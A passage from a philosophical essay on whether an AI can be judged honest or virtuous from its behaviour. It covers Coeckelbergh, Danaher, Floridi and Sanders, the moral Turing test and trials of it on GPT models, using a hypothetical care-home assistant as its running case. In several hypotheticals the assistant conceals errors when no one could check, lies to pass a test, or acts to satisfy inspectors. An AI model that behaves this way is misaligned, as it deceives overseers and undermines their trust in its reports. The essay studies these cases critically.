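Philosophers have usually held that moral agency depends on mental capacities such as free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) objects that we cannot establish whether a machine has these capacities, and that we don't establish this for one another either. He proposes asking instead how the machine appears to the people who deal with it.

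1. We cannot observe the mental states of other people, animals or machines.
2. We hold people responsible all the same, and we do so on the basis of how they appear to us when we deal with them.
3. This practice sustains moral life without any access to what is going on inside.
4. So if a machine appears to us as a moral agent, we are justified in treating it as one, to the extent that it appears so.

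He calls the agency and responsibility we then ascribe "virtual", and a machine that seems honest could have virtual honesty in the same sense. He didn't think any machine of the time appeared to be a moral agent, and he wanted users and designers to take the blame until one did. An assistant that finds its own mistake and explains it to the person who least wants to hear about it comes closer to appearing to be a moral agent than those machines did.

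Coeckelbergh replaces the question about inner reality rather than answering it. He allows that we may be living in an illusion about which beings really have agency, but he thinks this matters less than how we live with them. He can therefore say that Plato's unjust man is virtually just, and that the man's neighbours are justified in treating him accordingly, without having to say that he is just.

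He also wants to distinguish good judgements from bad ones. A court, he says, can't find out whether a defendant had free will at the moment of the crime. It can only reconstruct the scene and imagine being in the positions of the people involved, and some reconstructions are "more adequate than others". It is hard to explain what makes one more adequate without mentioning what really happened. Social acceptance can't be the test, because societies have also accepted verdicts that later evidence overturned. A better test would be how well a reconstruction fits with everything else that appears, including what comes to light later. That test might catch the shepherd, if a guard remembered a door that opened by itself on the night the king died, but it would never catch the man without a ring.

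The third premise also looks weaker for virtue than for responsibility. Coeckelbergh compares social life to the theatre, where nobody asks whether a good actor really has his character's desires. The audience can ignore the actor's desires because nothing it needs depends on them. Someone lending him money, however, has to care whether he is as trustworthy as the character he plays. People often call someone honest when deciding whether to rely on her, and much of what they would rely on her to do happens out of their sight.

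### Equivalent behaviour

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism. The view concerns moral status, and so what we owe to robots rather than how good they are.

1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its performance to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly equivalent in their performance to such beings.
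3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

He calls a robot roughly equivalent to another being if it consistently behaves like that being in the relevant ways. He allows that consciousness may be what gives a being its status, but claims that behaviour is enough to justify believing a being is conscious, because we have no other way to tell. He also argues that we must be consistent. If we think a dog's yelping and flinching justify our duties to it, we must either accept the same duties to a robot that yelps and flinches or reconsider the duties we based on the dog's behaviour.

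None of this yet bears on virtue, since a liar and a newborn baby both have full moral status. But in *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher describes ethical behaviourism as a general strategy. He has also used it to ask whether a machine could be a friend or a lover, and says that only the relevant behaviour changes from case to case. He doesn't make the corresponding argument for honesty in either paper, but it would go as follows.

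1. If a machine consistently behaves like a person whom people widely agree to be honest, we are justified in believing that the machine is honest.
2. A machine can consistently behave like such a person.
3. So we can be justified in believing that a machine is honest.

The argument works better for honesty than for moral status in one respect. Pain is a feeling, and a scream is only an effect of it, but honesty is at least partly a disposition to act. Anyone who watched the assistant in enough different situations would therefore see it exercise that disposition.

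The first premise, however, has lost much of its support. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, criticises the theory but grants that it works for human beings. Once we have seen enough of someone's behaviour to know they are human, we don't doubt their moral status. But we can't tell whether someone is honest just from knowing they are human, and a competent fraud may behave like an honest colleague for years. So even among people, similar behaviour is a less reliable guide to virtue than to moral status.

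The consequences of a mistake also differ, so caution favours a low threshold for granting moral status but a high one for accepting that an AI is honest. Danaher notes that philosophers usually respond to uncertainty about a being's moral status by including it, because excluding a being that deserves concern is worse than including one that doesn't. In the care home, a manager who wrongly doubts the assistant's honesty wastes some of a pharmacist's time, while one who wrongly trusts it may leave a resident on ten times the right dose.

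### The robot dog, and Danaher's reply

In his main objection, Smids argues that we get from behaviour to what lies behind it by inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain what we observe. If someone kicks a real dog and it screams, the best explanation is that it feels pain. If a robot dog behaves the same way, it may feel pain, but we also know that its designers built it to simulate pain behaviour, and that it has no nerves and no common ancestry with us. Simulation is then by far the better explanation. Smids sees no reason for this inference to ignore how the robot was made or what it consists of.

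If the vendor had instructed the assistant to report dosing errors, the daughter would likewise have a second explanation for its report. But training a system to report errors might give it part of what honesty consists of, whereas building a robot to scream does nothing to make it feel pain. Knowing the design still helps an evaluator judge how far the tendency is likely to extend beyond dosing errors.

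Danaher replies that Smids conflates the property that gives a being moral status with the evidence that the property is present. Ethical behaviourism concerns only the evidence. He concedes that he can't be strictly neutral about the property, because pain behaviour is relevant only if the capacity to feel pain matters. He also accepts that one can state his argument as an inference to the best explanation. But he maintains that other kinds of evidence are less reliable than behaviour and so cannot defeat it. Scientists learned what many brain regions do by observing how people behave when those regions are damaged, so they still rely on behaviour when they infer a mental state from a brain scan.

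That is a reasonable reply about brains, but it doesn't resolve the case of the robot dog. One doesn't have to decipher the dog's circuits to learn that its designers meant to simulate pain, since they may say so. In his earlier paper, Danaher argues that a being's origins shouldn't deprive it of moral status, pointing out that we wouldn't deny status to a genetically engineered child. Smids can agree, because he claims only that a robot's origins sometimes make one explanation of its behaviour better than another. Danaher could try to count the designers' plans as behaviour, as he already counts any externally observable pattern, including brain activity. But he would then be admitting all the evidence that Smids wants to use.

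Köhler argues against ethical behaviourism using the philosopher Ned Block's idea of a Blockhead, here imagined as the twin of a particular human being. A chip inside the twin holds a vast but finite list of everything that could ever happen to that person and how the person would respond, and the twin acts by looking up the response. Köhler thinks that the twin plainly has no mind, and that anyone who could save only one of them from a falling boulder should save the human. Danaher can exclude the twin by requiring similar internal workings as well as outward behaviour. Köhler answers that the theory then depends on functionalism, the disputed view that having a mind is a matter of internal organisation.

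Suppose the twin copies an honest nurse. It would admit an error in every situation she could meet, even if it had the ring. On Driver's view, this tendency might count as honesty because it would do as much good as hers. An Aristotelian would deny this because the twin looks up its answers and never considers whether they are true. Both sides know everything about the twin's behaviour, so behaviour can't settle their dispute. The argument for machine honesty first needs an account of what honesty requires, to show which equivalences between the twin and the nurse matter.

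As a thesis about evidence, the argument allows evaluators to be wrong. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg and is running up and down the street the next day. You were entitled to believe him at first and to change your mind later. The shepherd's neighbours could be justified in the same way. The perfectly unjust man's neighbours are justified in thinking him just for as long as he lives, but they are mistaken throughout. Danaher sometimes makes the stronger claim that a performance "can verify the presence of the metaphysical essence". That can't be right for justice, because a performance before a chosen audience verifies very little about what the performer does elsewhere.

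### Good and evil without a mind

In their 2004 paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose what they call a "mind-less morality", which does not require an agent to have a mind. As Coeckelbergh summarises it, a system is an agent if it changes its state in response to a stimulus (interactive), can also change its state without one (autonomous), and can alter the rules by which its state changes (adaptable).

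1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable is an agent, whether or not it has a mind.
2. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
3. Some artificial systems meet both conditions.
4. So some artificial systems are moral agents, although they are not responsible for what they do.

The care-home assistant is interactive because it responds to a mismatch with the pharmacy's list. If it also runs its own checks overnight and revises its procedure after a mistake, it is arguably autonomous and adaptable too. Its actions can do harm, so on Floridi and Sanders's account it could then be a source of good or evil. The care home could correct it or switch it off without anyone having to decide whether it deserved blame.

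They also say that whoever assesses such an agent chooses a set of observable features and a threshold that its actions must respect. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any violates it. For the assistant, the threshold might be that no user is left with a false belief about a dose.

This definition doesn't mention acceptance, and the evaluators can get the verdict wrong. The shepherd violates any sensible threshold when he kills the king, even though nobody sees him. The perfectly unjust man also violates it. But the man who never finds a ring counts as good because he has done nothing wrong, and so would an assistant that would conceal a certain kind of error but hasn't yet encountered one. Floridi and Sanders assess an agent's actions, and a record of actions isn't enough to assess a disposition.

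Coeckelbergh doubts that their approach escapes the human point of view as they intend, because people decide what counts as one system. In the care home, that decision affects the verdict. If "the system" includes the pharmacy's list and the vendor's instruction to report errors, the whole arrangement may be reliably truthful even if the language model alone is not.

### Evaluators who disagree

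Suppose the night staff read the same log as the pharmacist, the inspector and the daughter, but don't call the assistant honest. They object that it told the manager two of them had opened the record, and they say an honest colleague would have spoken to them first.

If acceptance by actual evaluators made a system honest, the assistant would be both honest and not honest, because the evaluators disagree about it. If the majority decided, the assistant could lose its honesty because the home hired three more people for the night shift. Treating it as honest relative to one group and not the other would remove the contradiction, but also the disagreement, since each group would be reporting its own attitude. The night staff think the inspector is wrong, and on this view they would have no way to say so.

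Coeckelbergh can accept that the assistant appears differently to different people, since he relates moral agency to how others experience it. If each group may treat the assistant as it appears to them, one may rely on it while the other does not. That is workable between strangers, but these groups use the same medication records. They would have to ask whose perception was more adequate, and then it matters whether either group has misread what the assistant did.

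Danaher's principle of consistency is more helpful. The night staff could ask whether they would call a human nurse dishonest for sending the same message. If they would call her honest but tactless, they should say the same of the assistant or explain the difference. If they would call her dishonest, the disagreement is about honesty rather than machines.

The case would be different if the night staff had seen something the others hadn't. Suppose they saw the assistant record a late dose as on time last month because a nurse asked it to. Danaher's approach would then favour the night staff's judgement, because they have more evidence. Ideal spectators would already know about the false record, and the inspector should change her mind when she learns of it.

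On Floridi and Sanders's account, the two groups could disagree about the log because they apply different thresholds. One requires full disclosure to the manager, and the other also requires fair dealing with colleagues. The same message can pass the first and fail the second, so the groups can agree about what the assistant did and still disagree about which threshold a care home should use.

Hume would ask the night staff to set aside their annoyance at being reported, and the manager's allies their relief at not being reported. Most of the disagreement might disappear. If some remained because impartial people value loyalty to colleagues differently, a follower of Hume might have to admit that there was no single answer to whether the assistant's readiness to name the staff was a virtue. There would still be an answer to whether it would name them again next month, when the manager hadn't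 asked and nobody was going to read the log, but neither group's approval could settle that.

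## The moral Turing test: the proposal, the objections and the trials

The pharmacist, the inspector and the night staff all knew that a program had written the report they were judging, and they had nothing to compare it with. Hiding who wrote each report, putting a nurse's report of a similar error beside the assistant's, and asking many people to judge the pair could give such verdicts more weight. Three philosophers proposed a test of this kind in 2000, and researchers have since tried modified versions of it on language models.

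### How the two tests work

The proposal adapts the test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. As Stahl recounts in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Turing thought it pointless to ask whether computers can think, because people define thinking so differently. He suggested a game instead, in which an observer holds a written conversation with a person and a computer and has a limited time to work out which is which. If observers get it wrong often enough, the computer can imitate a human being. Turing was more interested in whether a computer could do this than in whether it could think.

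In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test for a similar reason. They wanted to avoid choosing a theory of ethics, because philosophers disagree about what makes conduct right and a test built on one theory would satisfy only that theory's supporters.

1. A judge holds a written conversation about morality with a human and a machine.
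2. The judge says which of the two is the machine.
3. If judges identify the machine no more often than they would by guessing, it passes, and by this criterion it is a moral agent.

Judges who guess will be right about half the time, though rarely exactly half. Over 100 conversations, guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers about three times in a hundred, so a score of 60 is fair evidence that the judges can tell the machine apart. Guessing would produce 55 or more nearly one time in five, so a score of 55 is much weaker evidence. Over 1,000 conversations, guessing would reach 55% less than once in a thousand trials. A slightly recognisable machine can therefore pass a small trial and fail a large one, so a reported pass means little unless we know how many judgements were made.

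Allen and his colleagues also described a version that uses actions instead of conversation. Judges read paired descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed, and again try to pick out the machine. Allen and his colleagues saw a problem with this version, since a machine might be easy to recognise because it consistently acts better than a person would.

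Suppose the judges read two reports of a tenfold dosing error. The assistant's report gives both doses, admits the mistake and names everyone who opened the record. The nurse's report mentions "a small discrepancy, now sorted". If the judges know that nurses in this home tend to play down their errors, they will identify the assistant at once, and it will fail the test because it was franker than the nurse.

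In the comparative moral Turing test, judges compare a human and a machine and say whether either is less moral than the other. The machine passes unless they judge it to be the less moral one. Unlike in the original moral Turing test, it can pass even if the judges can tell which one is the machine or consider it more moral than the human.

This change loses an advantage of the original test, which avoided disputes about ethical standards because the judges only had to say who was who. To say which agent is less moral, judges have to apply their own standards, which may differ from one judge to another. The night staff thought an honest colleague would have spoken to them before naming them to the manager, so a panel of night staff might fail the assistant on the same pair of reports for which a panel of inspectors would pass it.

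The result also depends on which human the assistant is compared with. Almost any candid report will pass if the nurse in the comparison plays down her errors, but an assistant that most care homes would be glad to have might fail if it is compared with the most scrupulous nurse. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, gives a reason to doubt whether human conduct is the right standard at all. People often act immorally, and we might not accept the same behaviour from machines, which don't face the same temptations and pressures. We may think a nurse basically decent even if she once hid an error at the end of a double shift. An assistant with the same failing, sold to a thousand homes, would hide a great many errors and would not have exhaustion as an excuse.

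### Talking about morality and acting morally

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures the wrong ability. They distinguish attributing a moral quality to an action from performing a moral action. Someone can correctly say that it was good of Mr X to help Mr Y, yet never help anyone. If a machine answers a judge's questions about right and wrong, the judge learns that it can attribute moral qualities, but not how it would act.

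An honest person and a dishonest one would give the same answer to most questions a judge would think of asking. A dishonest nurse knows as well as an honest one that hiding a dosing error from a manager is wrong, and she has every reason to say so when asked.

But people exercise honesty largely by speaking. If the shift manager asks the assistant whether it entered the wrong dose, its reply is an honest or dishonest act. A conversation could therefore test honesty to some extent, if the judges asked about things the machine was under some pressure to conceal and could check its answers. It is much harder to see how a conversation could test courage or generosity this way.

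Thomas and Hussain also reject the version that uses descriptions, because a description of an action is not the action. That seems too quick, since Allen and his colleagues required the actions to be real, and an inspector who reads a true account of what a nurse did learns something about her conduct. The difficulty is that the account's writer has to leave out whatever would identify the agent, and some of that may matter morally. Suppose the assistant wrote to the manager four seconds after finding the error, while the nurse waited until the end of her shift. Including the times would show the judges which agent is the machine, but omitting them would hide the nurse's delay.

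### Arnold and Scheutz's objections

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that the test is flawed because it is based on imitation, and that a version based on actions has the same flaws. They think such tests are vulnerable to deception and inadequate reasoning, and that a system can pass them while performing worse morally than it is capable of.

Deception is a serious problem when the virtue being judged is honesty. A judge in the original test can ask, "Are you a machine?" A machine that answers truthfully will fail, so it can pass only by lying or changing the subject.

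The original test can miss inadequate reasoning because judges see only the results, which may look sound even when the reasoning was poor. It can also encourage inferior performance. If judges can tell an assistant from a human because its reports are unusually complete, its developers can improve its score by making the reports vaguer.

In the comparative test, a machine no longer has an incentive to be vague, and it no longer has to pass for a person. It could still mislead the judges, for instance by sounding more concerned about the resident than its actions justify, and the judges still don't see its reasoning.

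Stahl expected reasoning to be the obstacle to passing the moral Turing test. He thought that the computers of 2004 could not be moral agents because they didn't grasp the meaning of the data they processed. To grasp it, he argued, a machine would need to understand the wider world of meaning and practice, which requires a physical existence, among other things. He expected computers without this understanding to have trouble with the test.

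Later trials count against that prediction, since judges have rated moral explanations by language models, which have no bodies, above explanations by people. These models may understand more than Stahl would have allowed, or the test may require less understanding than he supposed. We can't tell which from a pass, because either possibility is consistent with it.

Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply on its behalf in 2025. One argument in its favour is that job interviews have many of the same weaknesses, yet employers still learn something from them. That is a good reason to count a pass as evidence. But employers don't think a good interview makes someone honest, so the comparison doesn't support the stronger criterion that Allen and his colleagues proposed, on which passing makes a machine a moral agent.

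### Verification, and whether it is possible for a trained network

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the moral Turing test with verification. Designers would build a system whose reasoning is transparent and which explicitly represents how it uses norms to reach a decision. An inspector could then work out from the design how the system will behave, instead of generalising from a sample of its behaviour.

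An inspector can learn how an ordinary records program will behave by reading its code. Suppose the program has a rule that whenever a dose differs from the pharmacy's list, it sends the shift manager both figures and the name of whoever made the entry. If the inspector reads the rule and checks that nothing else in the program overrides it, she can conclude that the program will report every mismatch, even on nights when nobody is watching, which no collection of past logs could show. The program will still miss a wrong dose if the pharmacy's list contains the same mistake.

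The care-home assistant has no such rule for her to read, because its tendencies come from training. Even with a complete copy of its parameters, she might not know what it will do when a manager asks it to keep quiet.

The care home could enforce the rule outside the language model, with a small conventional program that compares each entry with the list and notifies the manager whatever the model does. An inspector could verify that program, and residents would be better protected. But the program would cover only what someone had managed to state as a rule. The model might still add a note that gave both doses correctly but left the manager thinking the resident had never received the wrong one. It is very hard to write a rule against every true but misleading statement, which is one reason to want an honest assistant.

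The vendor could also make the model write out its reasoning before it acts and name the norm it is applying. This resembles what Arnold and Scheutz want, but the written reasoning is more output from the network, so the inspector would need separate evidence that the action depended on it. Researchers can look for such evidence inside the network, but their methods are incomplete. The conventional program doesn't raise this problem because it sends the notice by following the same rule that the inspector reads.

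For now, some parts of such a system can meet Arnold and Scheutz's standard, but the language model cannot. Even meeting it would not settle whether the system is virtuous, since a verified rule would show only that the home could rely on the system to report a certain kind of error.

### How people judge an AI in a story

If judges in a comparative test know which agent is the machine, the label alone may affect their verdict. In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) investigated this using stories in which either a human or an AI behaved virtuously or viciously. Participants judged how virtuous or vicious the agent was. The stories covered truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour, all areas in which virtue ethicists recognise particular virtues.

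Participants ascribed moral character to the AIs, but less strongly than to the humans, and gave varied and complex explanations for their judgements. Weaker judgements overall fit better with doubt about whether an AI has a character to judge than with simple dislike of machines, which would lead people to give an AI less credit for good conduct and more blame for bad.

Gamez and colleagues connect the result to "relational" views, which hold that a being's membership of the moral community depends on how others relate to it. They argue that virtuous machines would belong to that community on such views, though our relationships with them might still differ substantially from our relationships with people. Someone who thinks virtue is a disposition would take the result as evidence about the participants, because the AIs were characters in stories and the researchers had decided how they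 behaved. The study tested no real system, so new models don't make its result out of date, although people's attitudes to AI may well have changed since 2020.

### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both tests on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. As far as they knew, nobody had systematically carried out either test before.

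The researchers used ten short descriptions of acts that people might object to. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer to each. GPT-4 got the same questions with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer every time. They corrected grammar where necessary and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". GPT-4's answers were still longer on average, at 405 characters against 324.

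The judges were 286 American adults from a sample chosen to represent the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They saw each student's answer beside GPT-4's and chose the better one on ten qualities, or said they had no preference. One question asked which author was "more morally virtuous". The researchers didn't mention computers at this stage, and only seven judges later guessed that an AI had written any of the answers.

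For each quality, a judge's score could range from 10 points in the students' favour to 10 points in GPT-4's. On virtue, the average was 1.17 points in GPT-4's favour and the median was one point, which is what a judge would score by choosing GPT-4 four times, the student three times and neither three times. GPT-4 also led on trustworthiness, fairness, rationality, intelligence and being a better person, and the judges agreed with it more. They saw no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers report a large effect for overall quality, but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently the judges favoured GPT-4, and on virtue most of them didn't favour it strongly.

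GPT-4's biggest leads were in intelligence (2.96 points) and rationality (2.40). Its leads in virtue, fairness and being a better person were all less than half its lead in intelligence. The ten ratings were also correlated closely enough for the researchers to combine them into a single score. We would expect this pattern if judges formed a general impression of which answer was better written and let it influence how they rated the author. They had little other evidence, since each judge had read one paragraph by each author about why, for instance, armed robbery is wrong. Plenty of people who aren't virtuous could write a good paragraph about that.

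The judges then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and went through the pairs again to identify the chatbot's answer. About 80% of them were right more than half the time. The share who identified GPT-4's answer correctly ranged from 58% for the story about setting a fire to 82% for the one about trying on a shirt in a shop, and was significantly above chance in nine of the ten pairs.

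GPT-4 therefore failed the original test and passed the comparative one, a combination that Allen and his colleagues had anticipated. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the judges may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but their figures offer only limited support for this. The judges preferred GPT-4 more strongly on moral wrongs than on breaches of convention, so quality should have made it easier to recognise in the answers about moral wrongs. They were slightly better at recognising it in the answers about convention. When asked how the answers differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, though they were asked after learning that a computer was involved.

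The trial has other limits. It used one answer per question from one model, and the judges couldn't ask follow-up questions. In Turing's game the machine tries to pass as a person, but nobody told GPT-4 to do this. The human answers were the best from a group of undergraduates, and people trained in ethics might have written better ones.

A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues compared GPT models with members of the public and with a newspaper ethics columnist, a much stronger opponent than a first-year student. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports that people rated the models' answers as superior in that study too. But columnists are good at writing moral advice, and readers who prefer a model's advice have still not seen how the model or the columnist behaves.

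Aharoni and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they worry that people will accept bad advice because it is well put. The judges' average willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice was only 2.38 on a five-point scale, although they had just preferred a chatbot's moral explanations without knowing that a chatbot wrote them.

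### Readers who had to guess the author

Garcia and colleagues studied how people's agreement with a moral judgement relates to their belief about who made it. Their paper came out in August 2026, but they collected the data between February and May 2024. They used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which dates from 2022.

The researchers took 60 scenarios from earlier moral psychology research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In "personal" dilemmas, the agent does the harm directly, for example by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification, and the researchers ran each model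 30 times on every scenario.

New participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, then each read about 45 of these responses, one at a time. They knew from the start that some came from an AI. For each response, they guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

The 77 participants who read davinci-002's answers mixed with human ones identified the source correctly 64% of the time, and the 76 who read davinci-003's did so 71% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so both models failed the original test, and the newer one was easier to recognise. Davinci-003 often repeated the wording of the question, for instance by beginning with "it is not appropriate to", and participants took the word "appropriate" as a sign of AI.

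Participants agreed more with the human answers in the scenarios with no moral content. In the personal dilemmas they agreed more with the AI answers, although this difference was significant only for davinci-003. In the impersonal dilemmas the source made no significant difference to agreement.

These results do not go far enough to confirm, as Garcia and colleagues say they do, that language models pass a comparative test. Participants said whether they agreed with an answer, but we can agree with someone we think no better than others, or disagree with someone we admire. Even on agreement, the models came out ahead in only one kind of scenario.

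The researchers also compared answers by whether participants believed a human or an AI had written them, regardless of the true source. In all three kinds of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI. Yet in the personal dilemmas, they tended to agree more with the answers the AI had actually written. It seems they often attributed answers they liked to a human.

The researchers think that people favour humans as members of their own group, and that this affects how they respond to the answers. But participants decided for themselves who had written each answer, so their disagreement with an answer might have caused their belief about its source. Someone who found an answer callous, for example, might have concluded that a machine wrote it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign the labels themselves, as Gamez and colleagues did in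 their stories. Garcia and colleagues also cite research on advertisements and other persuasive writing in which readers learned the true source. Knowing the source narrowed the AI's lead without lowering the ratings of its work, which suggests that readers rated the human work more generously, not the AI work more harshly.

A third group of 77 participants read davinci-002's answers after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them to sound more human. Its instructions were to keep the meaning, use simple language, shorten the text and make the occasional spelling mistake. These participants found the AI harder to recognise in every kind of scenario, though they still did better than chance. Changing only the style of a machine's answers can therefore substantially change its result on the original test.

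The rewriting also removed the preference for AI answers in the personal dilemmas, which suggests the preference had depended partly on wording. It is unclear which features of the wording mattered, because neither length nor typing errors predicted agreement when the researchers examined them separately. The rewriting may also have cut some of the reasoning, since it condensed each justification into one or two short sentences. Participants still agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI.

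Garcia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other models, and that newer models write considerably better moral justifications. They think the link between agreement and believed authorship comes from how people divide humans from machines rather than from how any particular model writes, so they expect it to last longest, though they say this also needs testing.

### What a fairer trial of the assistant would involve

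The trials with real models measured how people respond to short texts, and those responses varied with the wording and with what people believed about the author. The care home would need a different design to find out whether people judge its assistant's conduct to be more honest than a nurse's. It could simulate a shift in which the assistant and several nurses each discover a dosing error while a manager presses them to keep it out of the file. An editor could then rewrite all the reports in the same plain style, and a second person could check that the editing removed no relevant facts.

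The organisers should also label the reports "nurse" or "AI" at random, and tell the judges afterwards that they had done so. Suppose the judges then gave these average scores for honesty out of ten. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Labelled "nurse" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the assistant | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Reports by nurses | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The assistant's reports score 0.6 higher than the nurses' under either label. The "AI" label lowers a report's score by 0.8, whoever wrote it. If the judges had seen only true labels, the assistant would have scored 6.2 and the nurses 6.4, and the home would have concluded that its nurses were slightly more honest. Random labels let the organisers measure the judges' prejudice separately from the conduct.

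The home would have to test the version of the assistant it runs, try it on the same shift several times because its output can vary, and repeat the trial whenever the vendor replaced the model. It should also ask judges about honesty and clarity separately, since they may otherwise rate good writing as both honest and clear.

The judges would then compare what the assistant and the nurses did under pressure, which is closer to honesty than an essay about robbery is. But they would still be reading about a situation where someone else had planted the error and decided it was the thing to notice.

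## Why the same accepted conduct can come from different dispositions

Suppose the care home runs that trial, and the judges rate the assistant's reports as more honest than the nurses'. The home then has good grounds for accepting what the assistant did. But to conclude that the assistant is honest, the home has to infer a disposition from the reports, and several quite different dispositions could have led to them. Block gives a human example in which the same series of movements might be throwing if it has one mental cause, and a dance to get rid of ants if it has another.

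### Four explanations of one log

The assistant's original report to the manager could have come from concern for the resident, a tendency to tell someone who can help her about anything that may have harmed her. It could also have come from a learned rule to tell the shift manager whenever one of the assistant's own entries differs from the pharmacy's list. The assistant might also have a habit of sounding candid, so that it admits mistakes in frank language whenever the subject comes up. Finally, it might tend to do whatever will get the home through an inspection. If the software keeps a history of every change, a silent correction would look like a cover-up the next morning, and a frank report would be safer.

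1. The three readers have only the log from which to judge whether the assistant is honest.
2. Concern for the resident, the learned rule, the habit of sounding candid and the tendency to satisfy inspectors would each have produced this log.
3. If several dispositions predict some conduct equally well, observing that conduct gives no reason to prefer one of them to the others.
4. So the log gives the readers no reason to think that the assistant acted from concern rather than from one of the other three.

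The observed conduct fits several different dispositions, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The log is still evidence against a tendency to do whatever the manager wants, because that tendency would have led to a different message. Readers may have had reasons, before they opened the log, to think one of the four dispositions more likely than the rest. But the log can't add to those reasons, because all four would have led to the same message.

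They would lead to different conduct elsewhere, as these three variations on the case show.

| Situation | Concern for the resident | Learned rule | Habit of sounding candid | Tendency to satisfy inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager typed the wrong dose herself | Reports it | Says nothing | Says nothing unless asked | Reports it |
| The software keeps no history, so nobody could find the error | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it | Corrects it silently |
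| The manager asks about an error that never happened | Says there was none | Says there was none | May apologise for it anyway | Says there was none |

An evaluator who tried all three situations could tell the four dispositions apart. But the disposition she found still might not be honesty, since concern for the resident is closer to kindness. An assistant motivated only by such concern would tell the manager the truth here, but it might lie to the daughter next week to spare her a sleepless night.

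The same gap appears in formal logic. Govindarajulu and colleagues wanted a machine to learn traits from a few observations of someone it admired. In their system, a generalisation of some statements is any set of statements that logically implies all of them. "The assistant reports every dosing error" and "the assistant reports every dosing error that an inspector could discover" both imply the reports in the log, so both are generalisations of it. A learner needs another principle to choose between them, such as a preference for the simpler one, but the simpler one may be false.

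Zare finds a similar ambiguity in how an agent reads its situation. She distinguishes the actual context from the agent's estimate of it, and points out that two agents may follow the same policy even though one understands the situation less accurately. For example, one assistant might write to the manager because it recognises that she doesn't know about the wrong dose. Another might write to her because it mistakes her for the doctor on duty, whom it would also have told. The two messages could be identical, and an evaluator would discover the mistake only when the doctor and the manager needed different information.

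### A machine that looks up its answers

Further tests can distinguish dispositions that lead to different conduct in some situation. But Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that no conversation would expose as unintelligent. The machine is an earlier version of the artificial twin that Köhler used against Danaher, though Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

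Block's imaginary programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and people can type only so many in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers could choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would always answer sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

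One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block roughly estimates that there might be 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

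The reply works for that purpose, but it also means that a stored list is not a serious explanation of the care-home log. A language model has far too few parameters to hold such a list. If the assistant responds sensibly to thousands of situations nobody has described before, it must be doing more than looking up whole conversations. The example does show that behaviour, however much of it we see, can leave open how a system produces it.

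Block also describes a real machine, a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it would be silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. He added that judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

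He needed an exotic example because pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to take intelligence. But a person can behave as if in pain either because she is in pain or because she has an overwhelming desire to seem so. Honesty is like pain in this respect, since an ordinary fraud who wants badly enough to seem honest will tell the truth whenever anyone might check. So we don't need a machine with 10<sup>1500</sup> stored conversations to show that someone can seem honest without being honest. Unlike that machine, though, the fraud will behave differently once she is sure that nobody can check, so a good enough test could catch her.

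### Imitated reasoning

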